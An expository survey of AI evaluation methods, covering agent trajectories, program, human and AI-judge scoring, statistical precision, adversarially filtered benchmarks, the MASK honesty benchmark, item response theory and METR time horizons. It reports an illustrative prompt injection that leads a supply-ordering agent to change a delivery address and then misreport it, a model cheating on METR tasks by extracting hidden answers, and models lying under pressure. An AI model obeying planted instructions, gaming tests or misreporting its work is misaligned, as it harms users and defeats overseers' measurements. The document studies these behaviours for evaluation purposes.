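The record of a multiple-choice test can consist of just the prompt, the response and the settings. An agent's record must also include its tool calls, their results and any changes it made to files or databases. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, call such a record a trajectory. They count a test as interactive only if the system's earlier actions affect what it encounters next and that dependence matters for the judgement, so a conversation with every question scripted in advance doesn't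 qualify, however long it is.

A trajectory contains much that the agent did not produce. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a proposed open specification for evaluation records, separates entries that can show what an agent did from entries that show only what it was told. Suppose evaluators test an agent that orders laboratory supplies, and they have hidden an instruction on a supplier's web page that tells the agent to change the delivery address.

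| Entry in the record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The user's request for five litres of ethanol | The task the agent received |
| The web page with the hidden instruction | The agent met the attack |
| The agent's call to the ordering tool, with the new address | The agent tried to place the order as the attacker wanted |
| The tool's confirmation, read together with that call | The order went through |
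| The order database before and after | The delivery address changed |
| The agent's closing message that it used the normal address | What the agent claimed |
| An AI judge's comment that the agent "fell for the attack" | The judge's opinion |

The first two entries alone would not show that the agent did anything wrong. The evaluators wrote the web page's text before the run, so it is system-independent, although it appears only in the record of a system that opens the page. Bousetouane's rules require both the hidden instruction and an action to establish that the agent obeyed an instruction it should not have trusted. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also recommends checking whether an agent's account of its work matches what it did, and here the closing message contradicts the database.

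Bousetouane also distinguishes whether a failure occurred from how often it recurs. If the agent sends the order to the wrong address once and then behaves properly in ten reruns, the reruns are evidence of how often the failure happens, but the first failure still occurred.

Evaluators often collect all this detail but ignore most of it. Xuan and colleagues mapped existing interactive benchmarks and found that most still score only whether the agent completed the task. This can miss serious faults, since an agent may reach the right answer through an action it had no permission to take. An agent may also stay within its permissions and get the answer wrong, as Srivastava notes. Scoring the steps by comparing tool calls with a fixed sequence makes sense for a fixed workflow, but it would penalise a more flexible agent that found another acceptable route.

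Evaluators also have to record whether each failure was the system's or their own. If a network fault kept four of the 200 chemistry questions from reaching the model, the team could report 150 out of 200 (75%) or 150 out of 196 (76.5%). Liu and Han drop trials lost to infrastructure faults but keep trials in which an agent ran out of time or steps. Shi and colleagues found four tasks in which the testing software never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every trial timed out whatever the agent did.

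### Scoring by program

A program is the cheapest scorer, and it applies the same rule every time. But there is more than one way to score even a multiple-choice test. The harness can let the model write an answer and then search it for a letter, or it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D without having it write anything. El Filali and Bedar describe the second method as efficient and easy to reproduce, but warn that it may overestimate models that suit the format.

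Scoring programs are least reliable when a system satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, met this problem when it measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in human working time) at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% success rate. In some trials the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

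METR then had three ways to treat those trials:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting a cheated trial as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Leaving out the cheated trials removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. None of the three rules accounts for cheating that METR failed to detect. METR considered none of the figures robust, and instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude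 that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can influence how much the evaluated system cheats.

### Scoring by people

People can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form and judge qualities that no written rule covers, but their judgements vary. In Shi and colleagues' study, two experienced annotators read 200 records of failed agent runs and looked for 12 types of failure, such as a wrong fact or a bug in an algorithm. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.66 overall, but below 0.5 for six of the types. A count of agents that "misunderstood the task" may therefore depend on who counted them, especially when the category is vague.

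Large public comparisons, in which visitors choose between two answers, involve many more people. El Filali and Bedar caution that these voters may favour long or confident answers over accurate ones. Experts can judge accuracy better, but they are too slow and expensive to read every output.

### Scoring by another AI model

An AI judge can read thousands of outputs. Shi and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extend their labels from 200 records to 6,028. Its kappa against the human reference labels was 0.51, lower than the kappa between the two annotators, so the larger sample had noisier labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the three models whose runs it labelled. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that AI judges can be inconsistent from run to run and may share the biases of the system they assess.

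Evaluators often respond by asking several AI judges and taking a majority vote. This works well if the judges make mistakes independently. If they tend to fail on the same items, extra judges add little. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. With perfect correlation, they count as one.

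Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Part of the correlation may come from the choice of items, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree.

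Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation among newer and more accurate judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better response in 400 pairs with reference labels. They were right 91% to 93% of the time. Although the models came from three different companies, the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges.

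That estimate has a fairly wide 95% interval, from 0.42 to 0.68, because the judges made only about 30 errors each. Some of those errors could be mistakes in the reference labels, which would cause three good judges to be marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues' experiment does not identify the cause of the correlation. The panel's majority vote was still right on 93.3% of pairs, but an effective number of 1.4 means that agreement among the three judges is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts would be.

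Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from a larger set, with ten older judges voting on each pair, and tested whether one group of responses was significantly better than another. When they treated the 1,000 votes as independent observations, up to 28% of the samples gave a significant result that disappeared once they treated each pair as a single observation. As a safeguard, researchers can have people label a small sample and use it to measure how accurate the judges are and how often they fail together.

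### How precise the score is

The standard error of about three points on the 75% score comes from

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many items.

Repeating each item reduces a different part of the uncertainty. Let *V* be the variance between items in the system's chance of success, and *W* the average variance from one attempt to the next on the same item. With *n* items and *m* attempts at each, the standard error for the wider population of questions is

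$$\sqrt{\frac{V + W/m}{n}}$$

The model that always answers 100 questions correctly and has an even chance on the other 100 has *V* = 0.0625 and *W* = 0.125. With one attempt per question, the standard error is again 3.1 points. Ten attempts reduce it to 1.9 points, but unlimited attempts could not reduce it below 1.8, because the team still has only 200 questions. If the model instead always solved the same 150 questions and always failed the other 50, repeated attempts would not reduce the standard error.

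Ten attempts at each of 200 items produce 2,000 responses, but using 2,000 as the sample size in the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point, about half the correct value. The error comes from treating repeated attempts at the same item as independent, as if ten judges' votes on one pair were ten independent observations.

Repetition is still worthwhile because it shows whether the system is reliable on each item and how large a difference to expect from chance. Liu and Han estimate that they would detect a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time with 445 tasks.

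### When no failures appear

Safety tests often look for failures that are supposed to be rare, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To support the claim that the failure rate is below some limit with 95% confidence, evaluators need enough clean trials that a system at the limit would have produced such a result at most 5% of the time. They therefore solve

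$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure. A limit of 1% takes 299, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean trials. If all 200 trials in a test are clean, the result therefore supports a failure rate below about 1.5%, which could still mean thousands of failures in a product that handles a million requests.

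These numbers apply only if no failure occurs. With one failure, the evaluators would need 46 trials in total to support the 10% limit. They should also set the limit before the test, like any pass mark, as Srivastava requires.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Running one harmless request 2,995 times gives almost no evidence about other requests, and 2,995 varied but polite requests give little evidence about how the system responds to a user who is trying to cause a failure. The bound covers only failures that the scoring rule can detect, and it holds only if the system behaves in use as it does under test.

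## Evidence that falls on both sides of the line, or on neither

Asking whether evidence would be the same for another system classifies most evidence correctly, but it can mislead when the evaluated system helped make the test. Suppose a team has Claude write 200 chemistry questions and later gives them to several models, including Claude. When Claude is evaluated, the questions are a product of its own earlier behaviour, so they are not system-independent under the causal definition, even though every model gets the same ones. Readers therefore also need to know which AI systems helped make a test.

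### Items that AI systems failed

Some teams make a test difficult by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 public questions written by nearly 1,000 subject experts. Before an expert could submit a question, the team's software tested it on leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question was text-only. Every model had to get a short exact-answer question wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed, and human reviewers chose the exam from those.

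People wrote the questions and answers, but the questions were selected based on how six models behaved. The selection depends partly on o1's own failures, which makes o1's score artificially low. It doesn't depend on the behaviour of any model outside the six.

In an invented example, models A and B can each answer 200 of 400 draft questions, and 150 of these are the same. The team keeps only the 200 questions that A cannot answer. A then scores 0%, while B can answer 50 of them and scores 25%. The models did equally well on the drafts, so the filter created the whole gap. If A had failed some questions through bad luck, it would get a few of them right on a second attempt. Phan and colleagues use this to explain why their filter models scored above zero on the finished exam.

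Humanity's Last Exam used several leading models as a filter, keeping questions they failed. Of these models, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Among models outside the filter, Grok 2 scored 3.0% and o3-mini scored 13.4% (on text questions only). We can't tell from these scores how much the filter lowered the results, because o3-mini was also a newer model. Grok 2's low score suggests that questions that defeat several leading models tend to be hard for others too. The early scores are weak evidence of how much expert knowledge the filter models had, because the questions were chosen from those they failed. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design".

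An older experiment isolates the effect better. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models in turn to remove the easy items from four datasets, and ranked all 18 on what was left. A tested model almost always fell several places, and never rose, when the model used as the filter came from the same base model. Human annotators also agreed less on the remaining items, so this kind of filter keeps ambiguous and mislabelled questions along with the hard ones.

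Milder filters have a smaller effect, and readers can sometimes calculate its size. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, researchers generated 2,200 questions and gave them to four models. They kept for human review the 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly. Of these, 147 were answered correctly by no model, 256 by one and 610 by two, so the four models averaged 36% on this pool. The models must have averaged at least 57% on the full 2,200, because three or four of them answered each discarded question correctly. The selection alone therefore lowered their average by more than 20 percentage points.

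Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone does not remove all those that a model better at spotting clues can answer that way. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Some of the wrong options don't sound like real law, so a model can pick the right one without seeing the question. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same test.

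A filter can also favour the models used in it. If a safety test keeps prompts that a certain model refused, that model starts with a good score. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese, checked for this advantage by comparing 15 models from the five families used in filtering with three general-purpose models from other developers. Two of the five families scored higher than the three outside models. Both families already had a reputation for strong safety training, so the filter may not be the reason.

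### Tests that respond to the system

Some tests change while the system takes them. Burden and colleagues distinguish adaptive tests from interactive ones, in which a person guides the test as it runs.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from school and university testing. They used item response theory and the results of 102 other models to estimate each item's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The harness then gives the evaluated system an item, scores the answer, updates its estimate of the system's ability and chooses the next item. It repeats this until it has used a set number of items. Each time, it picks the unused item with the highest value of

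$$a^2\,p(1-p)$$

where *a* is the item's discrimination and *p* is the chance that a system of the estimated ability would answer it correctly. For two items with the same discrimination, an even chance of success gives 0.25*a*², while a 95% chance gives less than 0.05*a*². The harness therefore avoids questions that the system is almost certain to get right or wrong.

The item bank and the difficulty estimates are system-independent, because Hofmann and colleagues left the tested models and their close relatives out of the 102 models. The items a system receives depend on its answers, so the percentage correct is nearly useless for comparison. A weak model and a strong one may each get 15 of 30 questions right on very different sets of questions. The meaningful result is the ability estimate, which is only as good as the difficulty estimates used to calculate it.

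In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments with ten items per benchmark, the method's estimates missed a model's rank on a related benchmark by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier way of choosing items. They tested six open models at various stages of training, so the results may not hold for finished frontier models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same loop to safety tests.

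Other methods write new questions in response to a system. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a process that runs in rounds against each target model to save 50 questions per model for each attribute, such as race. Some models showed so little bias that the process reached its limit of 20 rounds before 50 questions were saved. Two models that both reached 50 would not necessarily be equally biased, because one might have needed many more rounds. Once pooled, the questions are a fixed set for any new model, but the original target models would face questions chosen partly for their own failures, much as o1 did on Humanity's Last Exam.

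In red-teaming, people or automated agents try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. In an automated audit, an AI auditor works from a short seed instruction, such as "find out whether the laboratory assistant will falsify a safety record". The auditor writes an opening message, reads the reply, then presses harder or tries another approach. The seed instruction does not depend on the system's behaviour, but every message after the first depends partly on the system's replies, so two systems that began from the same seed may be in entirely different situations after ten exchanges.

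A failure in an audit shows that the system can fail in that way. The proportion of audits that end in failure does not estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to cause failures. An audit that finds no failures may only mean that the auditor was not very good. To compare two systems, evaluators can keep the seeds, the auditor and the number of turns the same, and count audits rather than messages. They can also take an attack that succeeded on one system and replay it on the other, but this makes the first system look worse, because the attack was chosen for having worked on it.

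### Reference points taken from the system

An answer key gives the correct answers, but an honesty test also needs to establish what the system believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) infers this from the system's own answers. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie, which avoids the debate over whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

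Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some goal. Separately, the harness queries the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. An AI judge identifies which version of the proposition each response supports, and a program compares the results.

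| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie |
| Inconsistent | Not above 5% | No clear belief | Not counted as a lie |

In the fourth row, the model's answer under pressure is true but counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answers. Accuracy compares the neutral answers with a fact that doesn't depend on the system, while honesty compares two pieces of the system's own behaviour.

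Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When people labelled 150 examples, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its answers had been truthful. Its reports matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. This somewhat supports calling the contradictions lies, although a model's account of its own honesty is weak evidence.

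The headline honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so a model can raise it without being candid, either by evading questions or by having no consistent belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues report evasive answers separately, and readers should look at both figures.

Some MASK examples have a reference point that doesn't depend on the model being evaluated. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the six categories puts the relevant facts in the prompt, so the harness asks no neutral questions.

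Consistency tests go further and use no answer key. The evaluators supply a logical rule, for example that a compound cannot be both soluble and insoluble in water under the same conditions, and the system supplies both answers. Consistent answers may still be wrong, but if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If a system contradicts itself on 30 of 200 separate pairs of questions, at least 30 of its 400 answers are wrong, and possibly many more.

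### Items and answers from AI models

When a model writes a test that it later takes, its habits can shape both the questions and the responses. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this using translation tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each source language and scored all three models' translations. Each model ranked itself first overall on its own test.

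To find out why, the researchers also ran a version in which the models wrote the texts but a separate scoring program judged the translations. They measured bias as the number of places, out of three, by which a model ranked higher on its own test than on the other models' tests. These are the averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo:

| Model | Bias when it only wrote the test | Bias when it wrote and scored the test |
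|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 places | 0.26 places |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 places | 0.29 places |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 places | 0.55 places |

Most of GPT-4.1's bias was already present when it only wrote the test, while most of Claude's appeared when it also did the scoring. An outside judge would therefore remove much of the bias for Claude but little of it for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues trace the bias from writing the test to repetitive texts, which the model that wrote them translated better than other models did. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition.

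The effect may be smaller in widely used languages, where Xu and colleagues expect more varied writing. They chose languages for which models have little training data. They also had no perfect standard for the true ranking, so they relied on the other two models' assessments. Checking whether the writer and the evaluated system belong to the same family is a sensible precaution, because related models can share habits.

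AI models sometimes contribute only part of an item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) covers a multiple-choice version of GSM8K that keeps the original correct answers but takes its wrong options from the errors of 60 open-source models. Those options are likely to mislead the same models again. The audit also covers a set of factuality items that two AI judges labelled, which includes only items on which the judges agreed. If one of those judges later takes the test, it is scored against its own labels.

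The risk that a model will favour itself when grading is much smaller when it only has to match answers to a human-written key. In Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini marked every model's answers, including its own, against a short reference answer for each question.

### Facts about the system and its internal states

Facts such as architecture, training compute, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) belong on neither side of a two-way division. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, uses "white-box" evaluation for working out a system's performance by inspecting its program, and "black-box" evaluation for measuring it from behaviour. An analyst can prove, without watching a game, that a given noughts-and-crosses program never loses. Such proofs become difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex. A language model's weights largely determine how it will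 answer the chemistry questions, but nobody can work out its score by inspecting them.

Training compute predicts some results better than others. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings) between training compute and accuracy on MASK. The correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but score lower on honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because only a model with a consistent belief can receive a "lie" label, and larger models gave consistent answers to neutral prompts more often.

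Unlike weights, internal states, the values a model computes while it processes a prompt, exist only while the model runs. The taxonomy behind the causal definition counts them as dependent on the evaluated system, even though users never see them. Burden and colleagues exclude the study of inner workings from their survey of evaluation because they concentrate on direct measurements of behaviour.

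Ren and colleagues tried to make two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, more honest by changing their internal states. They ran each model on the same inputs with instructions to be honest and with instructions to be dishonest, and recorded how its internal states differed. They then trained a small addition to the model that shifted its states in the honest direction. Reported honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger one. An instruction to be honest, used alone, raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%.

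Changing the internal states changed the answers, so the recorded difference is connected to lying. The experiment does not show that someone could detect a particular lie by reading those states. The honesty score would also rise if the altered models had merely become more evasive, so researchers still need to check the internal measurements against what the models say.

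## Measuring how hard a task is, from the task and from the answers

Evaluators can learn little from an overall score about a system's chance of succeeding at a particular new task. To predict that chance, they also need to know how hard the task is. They can estimate difficulty from AI systems' answers, from the task's content, or from the time people need to do it.

### Difficulty from answers

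The simplest version of item response theory is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It has one number for each system, its ability, and one for each item, its difficulty:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

When a system's ability equals an item's difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A system with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

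Nobody observes abilities and difficulties directly, so a program estimates them from a table of responses. It adjusts all the values until the observed pattern of right and wrong answers is as likely as possible.

This works better than counting how many systems solved each item, because different systems often attempt different items. Suppose ten strong systems with ability 2 attempt item X, ten weak systems with ability −1 attempt item Y, and half of each group succeeds. The success rates are equal, but X has a difficulty of 2 and Y a difficulty of −1. A system with ability 0 would have a 12% chance of solving X and a 73% chance of solving Y. The program can place the two groups on the same scale only if they have also attempted some of the same items.

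The scale has no natural zero, so analysts have to choose one. If someone adds 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the system above has ability 11 and the items have difficulties 10 and 12. The gaps are still 1 and −1, so the predictions are still 73% and 27%. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) fitted the model to results from about 500 AI agents and put the zero at the agents' average ability. Adding many stronger agents would then lower every difficulty, although no task had become easier. In versions of the model that also give each item a discrimination value, the scale has no natural unit either, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction.

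A shift of the whole scale does no harm as long as people compare only numbers from the same fit. A more serious problem is that the order of the items by difficulty can depend on which systems took the test. Suppose 80 of 100 systems are good at calculation, with a 90% chance of solving a calculation item and a 30% chance of solving a recall item. The other 20 are good at recall and have the opposite chances. On average, 78 systems solve the calculation item and 42 solve the recall item, so recall looks harder. If 20 systems are good at calculation and 80 are good at recall, the numbers swap and calculation looks harder. The Rasch model cannot represent the difference between these two kinds of system, because it has only one ability for each system.

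Difficulty estimates from a large pool of systems can hold for systems outside it. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for six datasets, using the published answers of more than 4,000 language models on each. They sorted each dataset's items into ten groups by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which had not contributed to the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones. But the Qwen3 models are language models like those in the pool, so this result is only weak evidence that the estimates would hold for very different kinds of systems.

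### Difficulty from the task

Demand levels don't depend on a pool of test-takers, because a rater assigns them by reading the item. Zhou and colleagues based their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), on such ratings. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026.

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover other things that make an item hard. Each rubric describes the demand and then each level from 0 to "5 or above", with three example items per level. One example in the preprint is a puzzle in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

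The two remaining rubrics are "volume", or how long a competent person would need for the item, and "atypicality", or how unusual the item is. Zhou and colleagues include volume because test designers often make an item harder by putting more into it. A system that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right, although ten additions require no more mathematical skill than one. A nineteenth number, the item's unguessability, measures how much guessing can help.

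The method has two parts, which evaluators can carry out separately. In the task process, they start with a new item or benchmark:

1. An AI model applies the 18 rubrics to each item.
2. The evaluators collect the ratings into a demand profile, which shows how many items there are at each level of each demand.
3. If a system has already been through the system process, they can predict how it will do on the new items.

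For the preprint, GPT-4o gave 18 ratings to each of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 annotations. The profiles suggest that some benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. A Chinese civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also demands considerable skill in most of the other abilities, so a system may score low for reasons unrelated to logic. Several tests of reasoning about time contain only a narrow range of levels, so they cannot distinguish a system that reasons well about time from one that reasons very well.

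In the system process, the evaluators start with a new system:

1. They run it on the rated items.
2. For each demand, they plot its success rate against the demand level, fit a curve and read off an ability.
3. They can also train a small prediction program, which Zhou and colleagues call an assessor, on the system's successes and failures.

A model's ability is the demand level at which its fitted curve passes through 50%. To keep other demands from distorting the curve, the evaluators use only items whose other demands are no higher than the one they are plotting. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 items. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of them right, and its curve gave an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 item to the test would lower the model's score to below 40%, but it would not change the model's success rate at each level or its ability.

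Comparing a system's ability profile with an item's demand profile can suggest why the system fails. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4. Unlike a Rasch ability, each of the system's abilities comes from its own results and does not change when other systems join the study.

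The abilities depend on an assumption about very hard items. Zhou and colleagues fitted each curve with an artificial point at level 20, where they set the success rate to zero, and gave this point half the total weight. Abilities above 5 are therefore extrapolated towards a point that nobody has tested. This affects the strongest models most. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models in the preprint, got 84% of the items right, and the collection has few good items at level 5 or above. Zhou and colleagues propose an additional rubric for such items, which would extend the scale to level 10 without changing the older ratings.

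### How well demand levels predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of the 15 models, using only the 19 numbers for each item. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One used standard word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained to predict success from the full question.

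The table shows discrimination and calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones. Discrimination is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a model succeeds on 70% of the items to which the assessor gave an 80% chance, the gap for those items is 10 percentage points.

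| Items to predict | Measure | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | Discrimination | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 1.1 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Items from new tasks | Discrimination | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 2.2 points | 4.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
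| | Calibration error | 3.7 points | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model distinguishes the items a system will get right from those it will get wrong as well as the demand levels do. The demand levels do better on items from new sources, probably because an assessor that reads the text can learn clues that work in one benchmark and mislead in another. A more common method predicts the system's average score for every item, so it cannot distinguish between items.

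Even predictions from the demand levels are less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length before answering. Discrimination fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the collection, which lacks many combinations of demands and has too few very hard items.

All these predictions are about how a system that the evaluators have already run will do on new items. Evaluators cannot predict how a new system will do from the ratings alone, because each assessor learns from the successes and failures of the system whose results it predicts.

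### Doubts about the ratings

GPT-4o rated the tasks and was also one of the 15 models under test, so by the causal definition its ratings are not system-independent when GPT-4o is the evaluated system. Its results do not suggest that this made much difference. The demand levels predicted GPT-4o's successes better than any other model's, but so did the two assessors that did not use the ratings. On familiar tasks, the demand levels beat word embeddings by 0.030 for GPT-4o and by 0.034 on average.

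Five people also rated a sample of the items and discussed their differences until they agreed on a level. Average agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o's ratings was 0.86, a figure the preprint describes as a rank correlation in one place and an index of agreement in another. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B as raters, so a team evaluating GPT-4o can use another model's ratings.

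Any AI rater, not only GPT-4o, might give high levels to whatever looks hard for an AI model, whichever ability the rubric describes. Such ratings would predict the success of similar models very well, so good predictions cannot rule this out. The agreement with human raters is better evidence that the ratings measure what the rubrics describe, although it covers only a sample. Many of the demands are also correlated, and Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict success about as well as all 19 numbers. The evidence is therefore stronger for the prediction that a system will fail than for the explanation of which ability it lacks.

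The atypicality scale has a different weakness, because it gives each item only one rating although training data differs between systems. Zhou and colleagues included the scale because a system may succeed on a familiar item from memory. The rater judges how likely the item is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests, as a stand-in for whether it was in a system's training data. But an item first published on a website in 2023 may be in the training data of a model with data up to 2024, and cannot be in that of a model with data up to 2022.

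The rating can also be wrong for every system. If a chemistry teacher wrote a new question about diluting salt water, it would look very typical although no model had seen it. A bizarre puzzle would look atypical even if hundreds of websites had copied it along with its answer. Atypicality can help predict success on average, but determining whether a particular system has seen a particular item would take evidence about that system's training data or behaviour.

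### Difficulty in human time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) explain in *BRIDGE* that the times for the original set of 170 tasks are for people who know the field but have not seen the particular task before. These times do not depend on the AI system under test.

METR then runs the system on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, to its successes and failures:

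$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the system's time horizon and *s* is the slope. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight. If *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is

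$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.6 \times 2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.2}} \approx 0.23$$

| Human time for the task | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A system with a one-hour horizon therefore has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, so it does not reliably complete tasks of up to an hour. The hour refers to how long the tasks take humans, so it does not show how long the system itself can work. A system with the same horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% chance on tasks of about 27 minutes, but only an 8% chance on a four-hour task.

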